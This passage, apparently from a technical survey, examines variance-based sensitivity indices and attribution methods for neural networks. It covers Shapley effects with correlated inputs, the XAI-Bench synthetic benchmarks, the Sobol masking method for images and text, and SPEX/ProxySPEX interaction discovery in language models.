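| Hierarchically orthogonal component | 0 | 0.011 | 1 |

### Separate shares for variance and covariance

Hierarchically orthogonal components can still be correlated with each other, so Chastaing and colleagues include their covariances in the indices. They define the index of a set u as the variance of f_u plus the covariances of f_u with the other components, all divided by Var f. These indices always add up to one, and they equal the Sobol indices when the inputs are independent.

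Li, Rabitz and colleagues proposed in 2010 to report the two parts separately, as a structural share from the variance and a correlative share from the covariances. For x1 + x2 at ρ = 0.5, each input has a structural share of 1/3 and a correlative share of 1/6.

The covariances can be negative, and so can the combined index. Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021), in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*, consider this a serious obstacle to reading the indices as shares of variance. Take x1 + 0.2·x2 with ρ = −0.5, which has variance 0.84:

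| Input | Structural share | Correlative share | Combined index |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1.190 | −0.119 | 1.071 |
| x2 | 0.048 | −0.119 | −0.071 |

The index of x2 is negative because x2 partly offsets x1. Without the term 0.2·x2, the variance would be 1 instead of 0.84. The negative index is useful information about the function and its data, but −7% is hard to compare with a squared attribution, which is never negative. The structural share is a better reference for that comparison, although structural shares need not add up to one.

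### Shapley effects for dependent inputs

Shapley effects avoid negative shares. They are defined from the variance that each set of inputs explains, not from components, and that variance is well defined for dependent inputs too. Song and colleagues recommended Shapley effects for such inputs in 2016.

With dependent inputs, Shapley effects still can't be negative and still add up to one. For x1 + 0.2·x2 above, x2 gets +0.071 instead of −0.071. Owen and Prieur add that Shapley effects exist for any function with finite variance, while the dependent-input ANOVA fails if the inputs lie on a simplex, as mixture proportions do because they must add up to one.

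When inputs are correlated, Shapley effects can assign variance to an input that the formula doesn't use. If f = x1 and x2 is an unused input that has correlation ρ with x1, Iooss and Prieur show that the Shapley effects of x1 and x2 are 1 − ρ²/2 and ρ²/2. At ρ = 0.9, the unused input gets 40.5% of the variance. The total index does better in this example, since T_2 is exactly zero.

The ordering S_i ≤ Shapley effect ≤ T_i also breaks down. For two normal inputs and a linear function, Iooss and Prieur find that the Shapley effect still lies between the other two, although either of these can be the larger one. But this isn't true in general. In x1 + x2·x3 with standard normal inputs, let only x1 and x3 be correlated. Their formulas give:

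| ρ between x1 and x3 | Index | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | S | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | Shapley effect | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0 | T | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.7 | S | 0.500 | 0 | 0.245 |
| 0.7 | Shapley effect | 0.418 | 0.291 | 0.291 |
| 0.7 | T | 0.255 | 0.500 | 0.255 |

At ρ = 0.7, the Shapley effect of x3 is larger than both its first-order and its total index. The Shapley effect of x2 also rises, although x2 is independent of both other inputs. It rises because x1 now carries information about x3, so learning x2 is already useful when we know only x1.

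Iooss and Prieur also estimated the indices of the Ishigami function with x1 and x3 correlated. The Shapley effects of x1 and x3 moved closer together as the correlation grew. The input x2 kept the same value for all three indices because it neither interacts nor correlates with the other two inputs.

Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, list two limitations: Shapley effects can't separate interaction from dependence, and they can credit an input that has no effect on the output. The first is easy to demonstrate with two functions:

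- x1 + x2, with a correlation of −0.5
- x1 + x2 + √2·x1·x2, with independent inputs

In both functions, each input alone explains a quarter of the variance and the two together explain all of it, so each input has S = 1/4, a Shapley effect of 1/2 and T = 3/4. Yet one function is additive, while the interaction accounts for half of the variance in the other. Any index that depends only on explained variances has the same value for both functions, whatever weights it uses.

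### Should an explanation follow the model or the data?

The choice between these references depends on what an attribution is meant to explain. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) described the options as true to the model or true to the data. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) summarises their position with two examples. We should use marginal removal to explain why a model denied someone a loan, because the question is about the model. We should use conditional removal to find out which genes are related to a drug response, because the question is about biology and the model is only a tool.

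The main argument for following the model is that an input the model ignores should get no credit. If a lender's model ignores applicants' age, a conditional attribution to age can still be large because age is correlated with income. An auditor could then wrongly conclude that the model uses age.

The main argument for conditional removal is that marginal removal depends on how the network behaves on inputs that never occur. In the earlier example, a network trained on data with a correlation of 0.99 learned x1² instead of x1·x2. The two functions make almost the same predictions on realistic inputs, and their conditional averages are also close, but marginal removal finds a pure interaction in x1·x2 and none in x1². This difference may not matter to someone who only uses the model on realistic inputs.

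Both arguments are right for the questions they address, but marginal removal seems the better default for testing whether attributions capture a network's interactions. With marginal removal, the interaction depends only on the function and the individual input distributions, and it stays at zero for null pairs. Conditional removal also requires estimating how each input depends on the others, which adds a source of error. This may partly explain why Oh found marginal removal more accurate on fitted models with correlated inputs.

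Each answer also determines the reference values. With conditional removal, the correlated indices that looked misleading above are the exact reference values for some methods. The mean square of the pure effect is still S_i·Var f, and the mean square of occlusion is still T_i·Var f. The covariance of SHAP with the output, divided by Var f, is still the Shapley effect. This follows because the covariance of E[f | x_S] with f equals the variance of E[f | x_S] for any set S, whether or not the inputs are independent.

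When f = x1, conditional SHAP assigns ρ·x2/2 to the unused input x2. The covariance of this attribution with the output is ρ²/2, the Shapley effect that Iooss and Prieur derived. A conditional method that gave x2 zero would fail this test. However, the formula for the mean square of SHAP does not hold for correlated inputs, because it relies on orthogonal components.

With marginal removal, the reference values come from the product of the marginals, so we have to draw both the points we explain and the replacement values from that distribution. Occlusion of x1 in x1·x2 gives x1·x2 at every point. The mean square of this attribution is 1 over independent points, which matches the unnormalised total index, but 1 + 2ρ² = 2.62 over data with a correlation of ρ = 0.9. Averaging over the real data would therefore make an exact method appear to overestimate the effect by 162%.

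### XAI-Bench

Conditional references are hard to compute on real data because we rarely have enough rows that share the same values of the inputs we keep. Liu and colleagues solve this with XAI-Bench, a library of synthetic datasets with known input distributions. The inputs can be normal, a mixture of normals or categorical. In most of their experiments, the inputs are standard normal and every pair has the same correlation ρ.

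For normal inputs, the conditional distribution has a simple formula. If we keep the inputs in group 2 at the values x_2, the removed inputs in group 1 are again normal, with

mean μ_1 + Σ_12·Σ_22⁻¹·(x_2 − μ_2) and covariance Σ_11 − Σ_12·Σ_22⁻¹·Σ_21

where the Σ terms are blocks of the covariance matrix. (The paper has a plus sign in the covariance, which is a misprint.) We can draw as many replacement values as we like from this distribution, and so calculate conditional Shapley values for any network to high accuracy.

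Liu and colleagues trained a network on data with ρ = 0.5 and an additive, nonlinear formula, then measured the correlation between each method's attributions and the conditional Shapley values. SHAPR, a version of SHAP that accounts for dependent inputs, scored 0.930, ordinary SHAP 0.810 and LIME 0.711. On simulated wine quality data with the same correlations as the real dataset, SHAPR scored 0.945 and SHAP 0.825.

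SHAPR estimates the conditional values used as the reference, while SHAP treats the inputs as independent and so estimates a different quantity. These scores therefore don't show that SHAP is less accurate. The library also supports marginal removal, so it could supply a matching reference for SHAP.

The same problem affects their finding that most methods become less faithful as the correlation rises. Their faithfulness score compares the attributions with the change in output under conditional occlusion. For a linear function, the exact marginal attribution to x_i is its coefficient times x_i, while conditional occlusion gives the coefficient times the part of x_i that the other inputs don't predict. These two quantities are proportional when ρ = 0, but the relationship weakens as ρ approaches 1. LIME's score fell by as much as 90% at ρ = 0.99, but part of that fall would have occurred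 even with a perfect marginal method.

In its present form, XAI-Bench tests the handling of correlation more than the handling of interactions. Three of its four types of formula are additive. The fourth, piecewise linear, contains interactions because it reverses the order of the coefficients when the sum of the inputs is negative. But Liu and colleagues compare only one score per input, so they can't check which inputs a method identifies as interacting.

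Formulas for that purpose would be easy to add. With the library's normal inputs, x1 + x2 can be used to test for false interactions, and x1·x2 has known values under every definition in this section. At ρ = 0.5, the interaction's share of the variance should be 1 for a method based on the product of the marginals and 0.36 for one based on hierarchical orthogonality.

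## High-dimensional inputs

Most of the test functions so far have fewer than a dozen inputs, but a small colour image has thousands and a long prompt has hundreds. With that many inputs, there are too many components to estimate, and most of them account for too little variance to measure. Single pixels or words also depend on their neighbours and mean little alone.

### The cost of counting

The images in CIFAR-10, a standard classification dataset, have 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 inputs. These form 4.7 million pairs and 4.8 billion triples. The full Sobol decomposition has 2^3072 − 1 variance components, a number with 925 digits.

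| Quantity | Evaluations per draw | d = 10 | d = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All total indices | d + 1 | 11 | 3,073 |
| All first-order and total indices | d + 2 | 12 | 3,074 |
| The same plus all pairs, by double difference | d + 2 + d(d − 1)/2 | 57 | 4,720,130 |
| All components | 2^d | 1,024 | about 10^925 |

With 1,000 draws, the single-input indices of a CIFAR-10 network take about 3 million evaluations, which is feasible. The pairs take 4.7 billion.

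Total indices can shorten the list of pairs to check. Every component that contains both i and j also counts toward T_i and T_j, so the pair's superset index can't exceed the smaller of T_i and T_j. If only 50 of the 3,072 inputs have a total index above our threshold, we need to check only 1,225 pairs. First-order indices don't allow this shortcut, because inputs without main effects can still interact.

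Shapley effects are harder to compute because they depend on the variance explained by every set of inputs. Monteiro and colleagues note that existing methods for Shapley effects of rare failures typically handle fewer than ten inputs.

### Shares too small to measure

Even with unlimited computing time for counting, the individual shares may be tiny. The g-function with all coefficients zero has a simple pattern:

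| d | S_i | All main effects together | T_i | Superset index of a pair | Mean dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.243 | 73% | 0.432 | 0.108 | 1.30 |
| 10 | 0.020 | 20% | 0.265 | 0.066 | 2.65 |
| 50 | 0.0000002 | 0.0009% | 0.250 | 0.063 | 12.5 |

Each main effect has variance 1/3 regardless of the number of inputs d, but the total variance is (4/3)^d − 1, so S_i shrinks exponentially as d grows. T_i also includes the interactions involving input i, whose combined variance grows along with the total, so it levels off at 1/4.

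With d = 10 and 1,000 draws, the calculated standard error of S_i is 0.042, about twice its true value of 0.020. An attribution method that reported no main effects would pass a test against such an estimate. Reducing the standard error to a tenth of the index's true value takes about 450,000 draws for S_i and 48,000 for T_i.

At d = 50, plain Monte Carlo fails for both indices. The same relative precision would take about 5·10¹⁵ draws for S_i and 8·10¹⁴ for T_i, even though T_i is not small. The output is a product of 50 factors between 0 and 2. Its mean is 1, but a typical value is around 2·10⁻⁷. Nearly all of the variance comes from rare, enormous outputs that a sample of ordinary size misses. Hoyt and Owen found the same problem for a product of d standard normals, where the variance of the estimated sum of total indices grows like 3^d. We know the values in the table only from the formula.

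Dilution also affects functions without large interactions. The average total index is the mean dimension divided by the number of inputs, so a network with 3,072 inputs and a mean dimension of 2 has an average total index of 0.00065. A fitted network with R² = 0.99 can have false effects of up to 0.01, so most of its true effects would be too small to distinguish from training errors.

A test function can avoid dilution by leaving most of its inputs unused. If we add 994 unused inputs to x1 + x2·x3 + x4·x5·x6, the total indices of the original six inputs each stay at 1/3, but the method has to find four interacting pairs among 499,500. This is a fair test of the search, but it doesn't resemble an image, where thousands of pixels each contribute a little.

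### What mean dimension can still tell

The mean dimension remains useful when the individual indices are too small to measure, because it requires only their sum. It also limits how much of the variance can come from interactions. If the mean dimension is ν, components with k or more inputs account for at most (ν − 1)/(k − 1) of the variance, since otherwise the mean would exceed ν. For k = 2, main effects therefore account for at least 2 − ν of the variance.

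For the digit classifier mentioned earlier, which is 98.5% accurate, Hoyt and Owen drew all 784 pixels independently, using 13 different distributions in turn. Some distributions gave pure black and white or uniform grey, and others took each pixel's value from a random real image. Most estimates used a million draws, or about 785 million evaluations of the network per distribution.

The highest mean dimension before the softmax layer was 1.92, so interactions of 100 or more pixels account for less than 1% of the variance in those scores. The bound on main effects is much looser. They account for at least 65% of the variance when the mean dimension is 1.35, the lowest value, but the bound drops to 8% at the highest.

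After softmax, the estimated mean dimension ranged from 2.83 to 36 when pixels were drawn from images of a single digit. For the probability of the digit 1, the estimate was 936 with black-and-white pixels and 4,109 with uniform grey pixels, although the mean dimension can't exceed 784. This probability hardly varies on such images, so the estimate divides by a variance close to zero. A benchmark should report the output variance alongside any normalised index, because the index is meaningless when the variance is tiny.

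These numbers measure the network's behaviour on images with independent pixels, which look little like real digits. Hahn and colleagues tried to get closer to real images with principal component analysis (PCA), which rewrites each image in uncorrelated coordinates. After training, they added a new first layer that converts these coordinates back into pixels, so the network needs no retraining and its output on unaltered images stays the same. They then swapped one coordinate at a time between real images.

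| CIFAR-10 network | Estimated mean dimension | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 2.97 | 29.6% |
| DenseNet-121 | 5.55 | 21.6% |
| ResNet-101 | 7.91 | 19.2% |

Deeper networks generally had higher values. Among five ResNets, the estimate rose from 6.14 with 18 layers to 8.06 with 101, then fell to 7.80 with 152. I wouldn't put much weight on that drop of 0.26, since the two values reported for ResNet-101, 7.91 and 8.06, differ by 0.15.

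PCA removes correlation but not dependence, as Hahn and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose z1 is standard normal and z2 equals z1 or −z1 with equal probability. The two are uncorrelated but always have the same absolute value. For the additive function z1² + z2², swapping one coordinate at a time gives a "mean dimension" of 0.5, below the true minimum of 1. Some of the layer averages that Hahn and colleagues report for LeNet-5 are also below 1, as low as 0.79, probably because of remaining dependence.

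PCA also changes which interactions exist. Let two neighbouring pixels x1 and x2 be correlated normals with equal variance. Their principal components are a = (x1 + x2)/√2 and b = (x1 − x2)/√2, which in this case are fully independent. Then

x1·x2 = (a² − b²)/2 and (x1² − x2²)/2 = a·b

The product of the two pixels is additive in the PCA coordinates, so its mean dimension there is 1. The difference of their squares is additive in the pixels but has mean dimension 2 in the PCA coordinates. Hahn recommends the PCA version only for relative comparisons between architectures, but this example shows that even those can rank two networks in the wrong order if the question is about interactions between pixels.

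### The Sobol attribution method

Another option is to stop treating pixels as the inputs. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, explain one image at a time by covering it with random masks. They divide the image into an 11 × 11 grid and draw an independent number m_i between 0 and 1 for each of the 121 regions. Each pixel x in region i then becomes

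m_i·x + (1 − m_i)·μ

where μ is a baseline such as black. At m_i = 1 the region is unchanged, and at m_i = 0 it disappears. The method estimates the total index of each m_i with the half mean squared change and displays the results as a heat map. With N = 32 draws, it takes 32·(121 + 2) = 3,936 runs of the network. The draws come from a quasi-random sequence, which covers the possible masks more evenly than independent draws would.

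The masks are independent by construction, so the ANOVA decomposition is valid however strongly the pixels depend on each other. But it decomposes the network's response to masking and does not take the data distribution into account. Suppose a network computes x1·x2, with one pixel per region and a black baseline of 0. The masked output is x1·x2·m1·m2. For any nonzero pixel values, each mask's main effect accounts for 3/7 of the variance and the interaction for only 1/7. If the Sobol indices were instead computed over the pixels, and these were independent standard normals, the interaction would account for all of the variance. A region that is already black has an index of zero, even if any other colour there would strongly change the network's output.

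The amount of interaction between regions also depends on how the inputs are grouped into them. For x1·x2 + x3·x4 with independent standard normal inputs, the regions {1, 2} and {3, 4} do not interact, but if the regions are {1, 3} and {2, 4}, all of the variance comes from their interaction.

On the pointing game, which measures how often the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the box around the object, the Sobol method reached 89.6% for a ResNet50 on the Pascal VOC photographs. RISE, the leading earlier method based on random masks, reached 86.4% and took twice as long. Grad-CAM, which uses the network's internal activations and gradients, reached 90.4% in a fraction of the time. Fel and colleagues also measured deletion, which removes pixels in order of importance and records how quickly the prediction falls, so lower scores are better. The Sobol method had the best deletion score among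 methods without access to the network's internals on all four networks tested, for example 0.121 against 0.127 for RISE on ResNet50V2. Integrated gradients did better on three of the four.

First-order indices of the same masks did worse, scoring 0.170 on ResNet50V2 (lower is better), which Fel and colleagues take as evidence that modelling interactions is critical. I think sampling error may explain part of the gap between first-order and total indices. With 32 independent draws, a first-order estimate has a standard error of roughly 0.2, while 121 first-order indices average at most 0.008. Much of this error is common to all regions and doesn't affect their ranking, but some of it does. Total indices are much easier to rank because their error shrinks as the index gets smaller. With only four draws they scored 0.151, still better than first-order indices with 32.

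On text, the Sobol method's performance depends heavily on the masks. When Fel and colleagues removed about half of the words at random, the method identified important words less well than simple occlusion, which removes one word at a time. With the language model BERT, the deletion scores (lower is better) were 0.662 for total indices, 0.598 for a version that adds a sign, and 0.531 for occlusion. Changing only the mask distribution, so that each mask removed far fewer words, improved the Sobol method's score to 0.527.

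Sobol indices can't provide an impartial test of this method. If the reference is the total index of the same masks, the method matches it by definition, and the comparison measures only sampling error. Fel and colleagues' convergence test is an example, since it compares each method with its own result after 10,000 runs. If the reference is the total index under the data distribution, the method will fail on x1·x2 even with perfect estimates. Ranking it against SHAP or integrated gradients by either reference would favor or penalize methods for how they define attribution.

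High scores also don't guarantee that people find the heat maps helpful. Fel (2024) reports in *Sparks of Explainability* that attribution methods helped users little in complex scenarios, though they were enough to identify biases in simpler ones.

A more interpretable alternative is to vary a few meaningful properties of the image. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) computes Sobol indices for several image augmentations applied at once, treating even a single neuron as the output. The experimenter chooses the augmentations and can draw them independently, which avoids all three problems. However, the indices do not show which parts of the image the network relies on.

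### Random masks and Fourier coefficients

If each mask only keeps or removes its input, with equal probability, the decomposition becomes very simple. Let s_i be +1 if we keep input i and −1 if we remove it. Any function of these masks has a unique expansion

h(s) = Σ_u a_u · Π_{i∈u} s_i

The numbers a_u are its Fourier coefficients. As in the test functions built from products of mean-zero inputs, each term is its own ANOVA component, with variance

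σ_u² = a_u²

*Sensitivity analysis of image classification models using generalized polynomial chaos* (2025) applies the same principle to other input distributions by fitting a polynomial to the classifier and calculating the Sobol indices from the fitted coefficients.

*The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (Demyanenko, Feinauer and colleagues, 2024) uses the expansion to define a Boolean mean dimension, measured by feeding a network independent random inputs of −1 and +1. As networks got larger, this measure peaked at the size where the network could just fit its training data, which is also where its test error peaked. The measure is easy to compute because the input distribution is known, but it describes the network's behavior on random noise rather than real data.

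The coefficients also determine the correct answer for attribution methods that average over random masks. The Banzhaf value of an input is the average change in output when we add it to a uniformly random subset of the others. This equals 2·a_i, so the main-effect variance of the input's mask is a quarter of the squared Banzhaf value. For a pair, the average double difference is 4·a_ij, so the pair's component variance is the square of that difference divided by 16.

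### SPEX and ProxySPEX

A prompt with 1,000 words has 2^1000 Fourier coefficients, so finding the important ones is possible only if there are few of them. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that most coefficients are close to zero and that the large ones each involve few inputs, usually fewer than five.

Their method first evaluates the language model on 256 masks, chosen in a pattern that sorts all coefficients into 256 buckets. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs gives the sum of the coefficients in each bucket. If only a few coefficients are large, many buckets contain just one of them, and the sum for such a bucket is approximately that coefficient.

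The next step is to find which set of inputs the coefficient belongs to. Switching one input between kept and removed throughout the pattern changes a coefficient's sign only if its set contains that input. Testing 1,000 inputs one by one would take 1,000 repetitions. SPEX instead switches groups of inputs chosen according to an error-correcting code, like those used to send messages over noisy channels, and decodes the set from about 50 repetitions. It does this with three different patterns, so that coefficients that share a bucket in one pattern can be separated in another. The total is about 3·256·50 = 38,400 runs of the model, compared with more than 8 trillion possible five-way interactions among 1,000 inputs.

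Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews and two question-answering datasets. They measured how well the recovered coefficients predict the model's output under new random masks, and report an R² up to 20% better than that of methods that score only single inputs. As with the fitted networks earlier, the prediction error limits how wrong the coefficients can be. If R² is 0.9 under fair random masks, the missed interactions together account for at most 10% of the variance. A method that scores only single inputs misses every interaction, so its R² can't exceed the sum of the first-order indices.

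The evidence for sparsity is fairly good, but most of the exhaustive checks use few inputs or a different expansion. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) finds that the strongest 3% to 5% of interactions nearly reproduce a language model's output on all masked versions of a prompt. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (2026) also finds very few significant interactions, but its image experiments use only ten inputs. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (2026) gives conditions under which interactions must be sparse, one of which is that no interaction is very large.

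These three works count AND-type interactions, which are active only if all their inputs are present, or similar OR-type interactions. A single AND of ten inputs has 1,024 Fourier coefficients of equal magnitude, so sparsity in one expansion doesn't guarantee sparsity in the other. The difference is small for interactions of two or three inputs, since an AND of three inputs has only eight coefficients.

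Tens of thousands of runs still take a lot of compute for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number about tenfold. The method runs the model on randomly masked inputs, fits boosted decision trees to its outputs, and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set on reviews and captioned images.

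ProxySPEX relies on the observation that when an interaction is large, interactions among subsets of its inputs are usually large too. Butler and colleagues took the sets of inputs with the largest coefficients and removed one input at a time. The smaller set's coefficient was also among the largest more than 80% of the time.

I suspect that masking produces much of this hierarchy. If a model multiplies three inputs and masking sets an input to zero, the masked output is proportional to m1·m2·m3, where m_i is 0 if input i is masked and 1 otherwise. This product has equally large coefficients for the triple, the three pairs and the three single inputs. The masked model does have this hierarchy, and it is useful for the search, but it doesn't show that the inputs have effects of their own in the data.

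### Tests with planted interactions

Nobody independently knows the right interactions for a language model, so accuracy on the model can't confirm that a method has found them. Butler and colleagues therefore also tried their approach on synthetic functions, using sums of staircases such as x1 + x1·x2 + x1·x2·x3, in which each interaction extends a smaller one. Boosted trees recovered these far better than the other models they tried, including random forests, but did worse on sparse functions without a hierarchy. Parity, for example, is hard for trees because a tree grows by choosing the single input that most reduces the error, and no single input reduces the error for parity.

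The coding of the masks decides which of these cases a planted function represents. Take x1 + x2·x3 + x4·x5·x6 again, hidden among 994 unused inputs:

| Coding of each mask | Nonzero coefficients, without the constant | Main effects | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or +1 | 3 | 33% | 67% |
| 0 or 1 | 11 | 77% | 23% |

When the inputs take the values −1 and +1, the pair {2, 3} and the triple {4, 5, 6} have no smaller subsets with nonzero coefficients that could lead a tree to them. When the inputs are 0 and 1, every subset of an interacting set has its own coefficient, and a method could reach an R² of 0.77 without finding any interactions. The first version tests whether a method can find interactions without help from smaller subsets, while the second is closer to masking words in a prompt.
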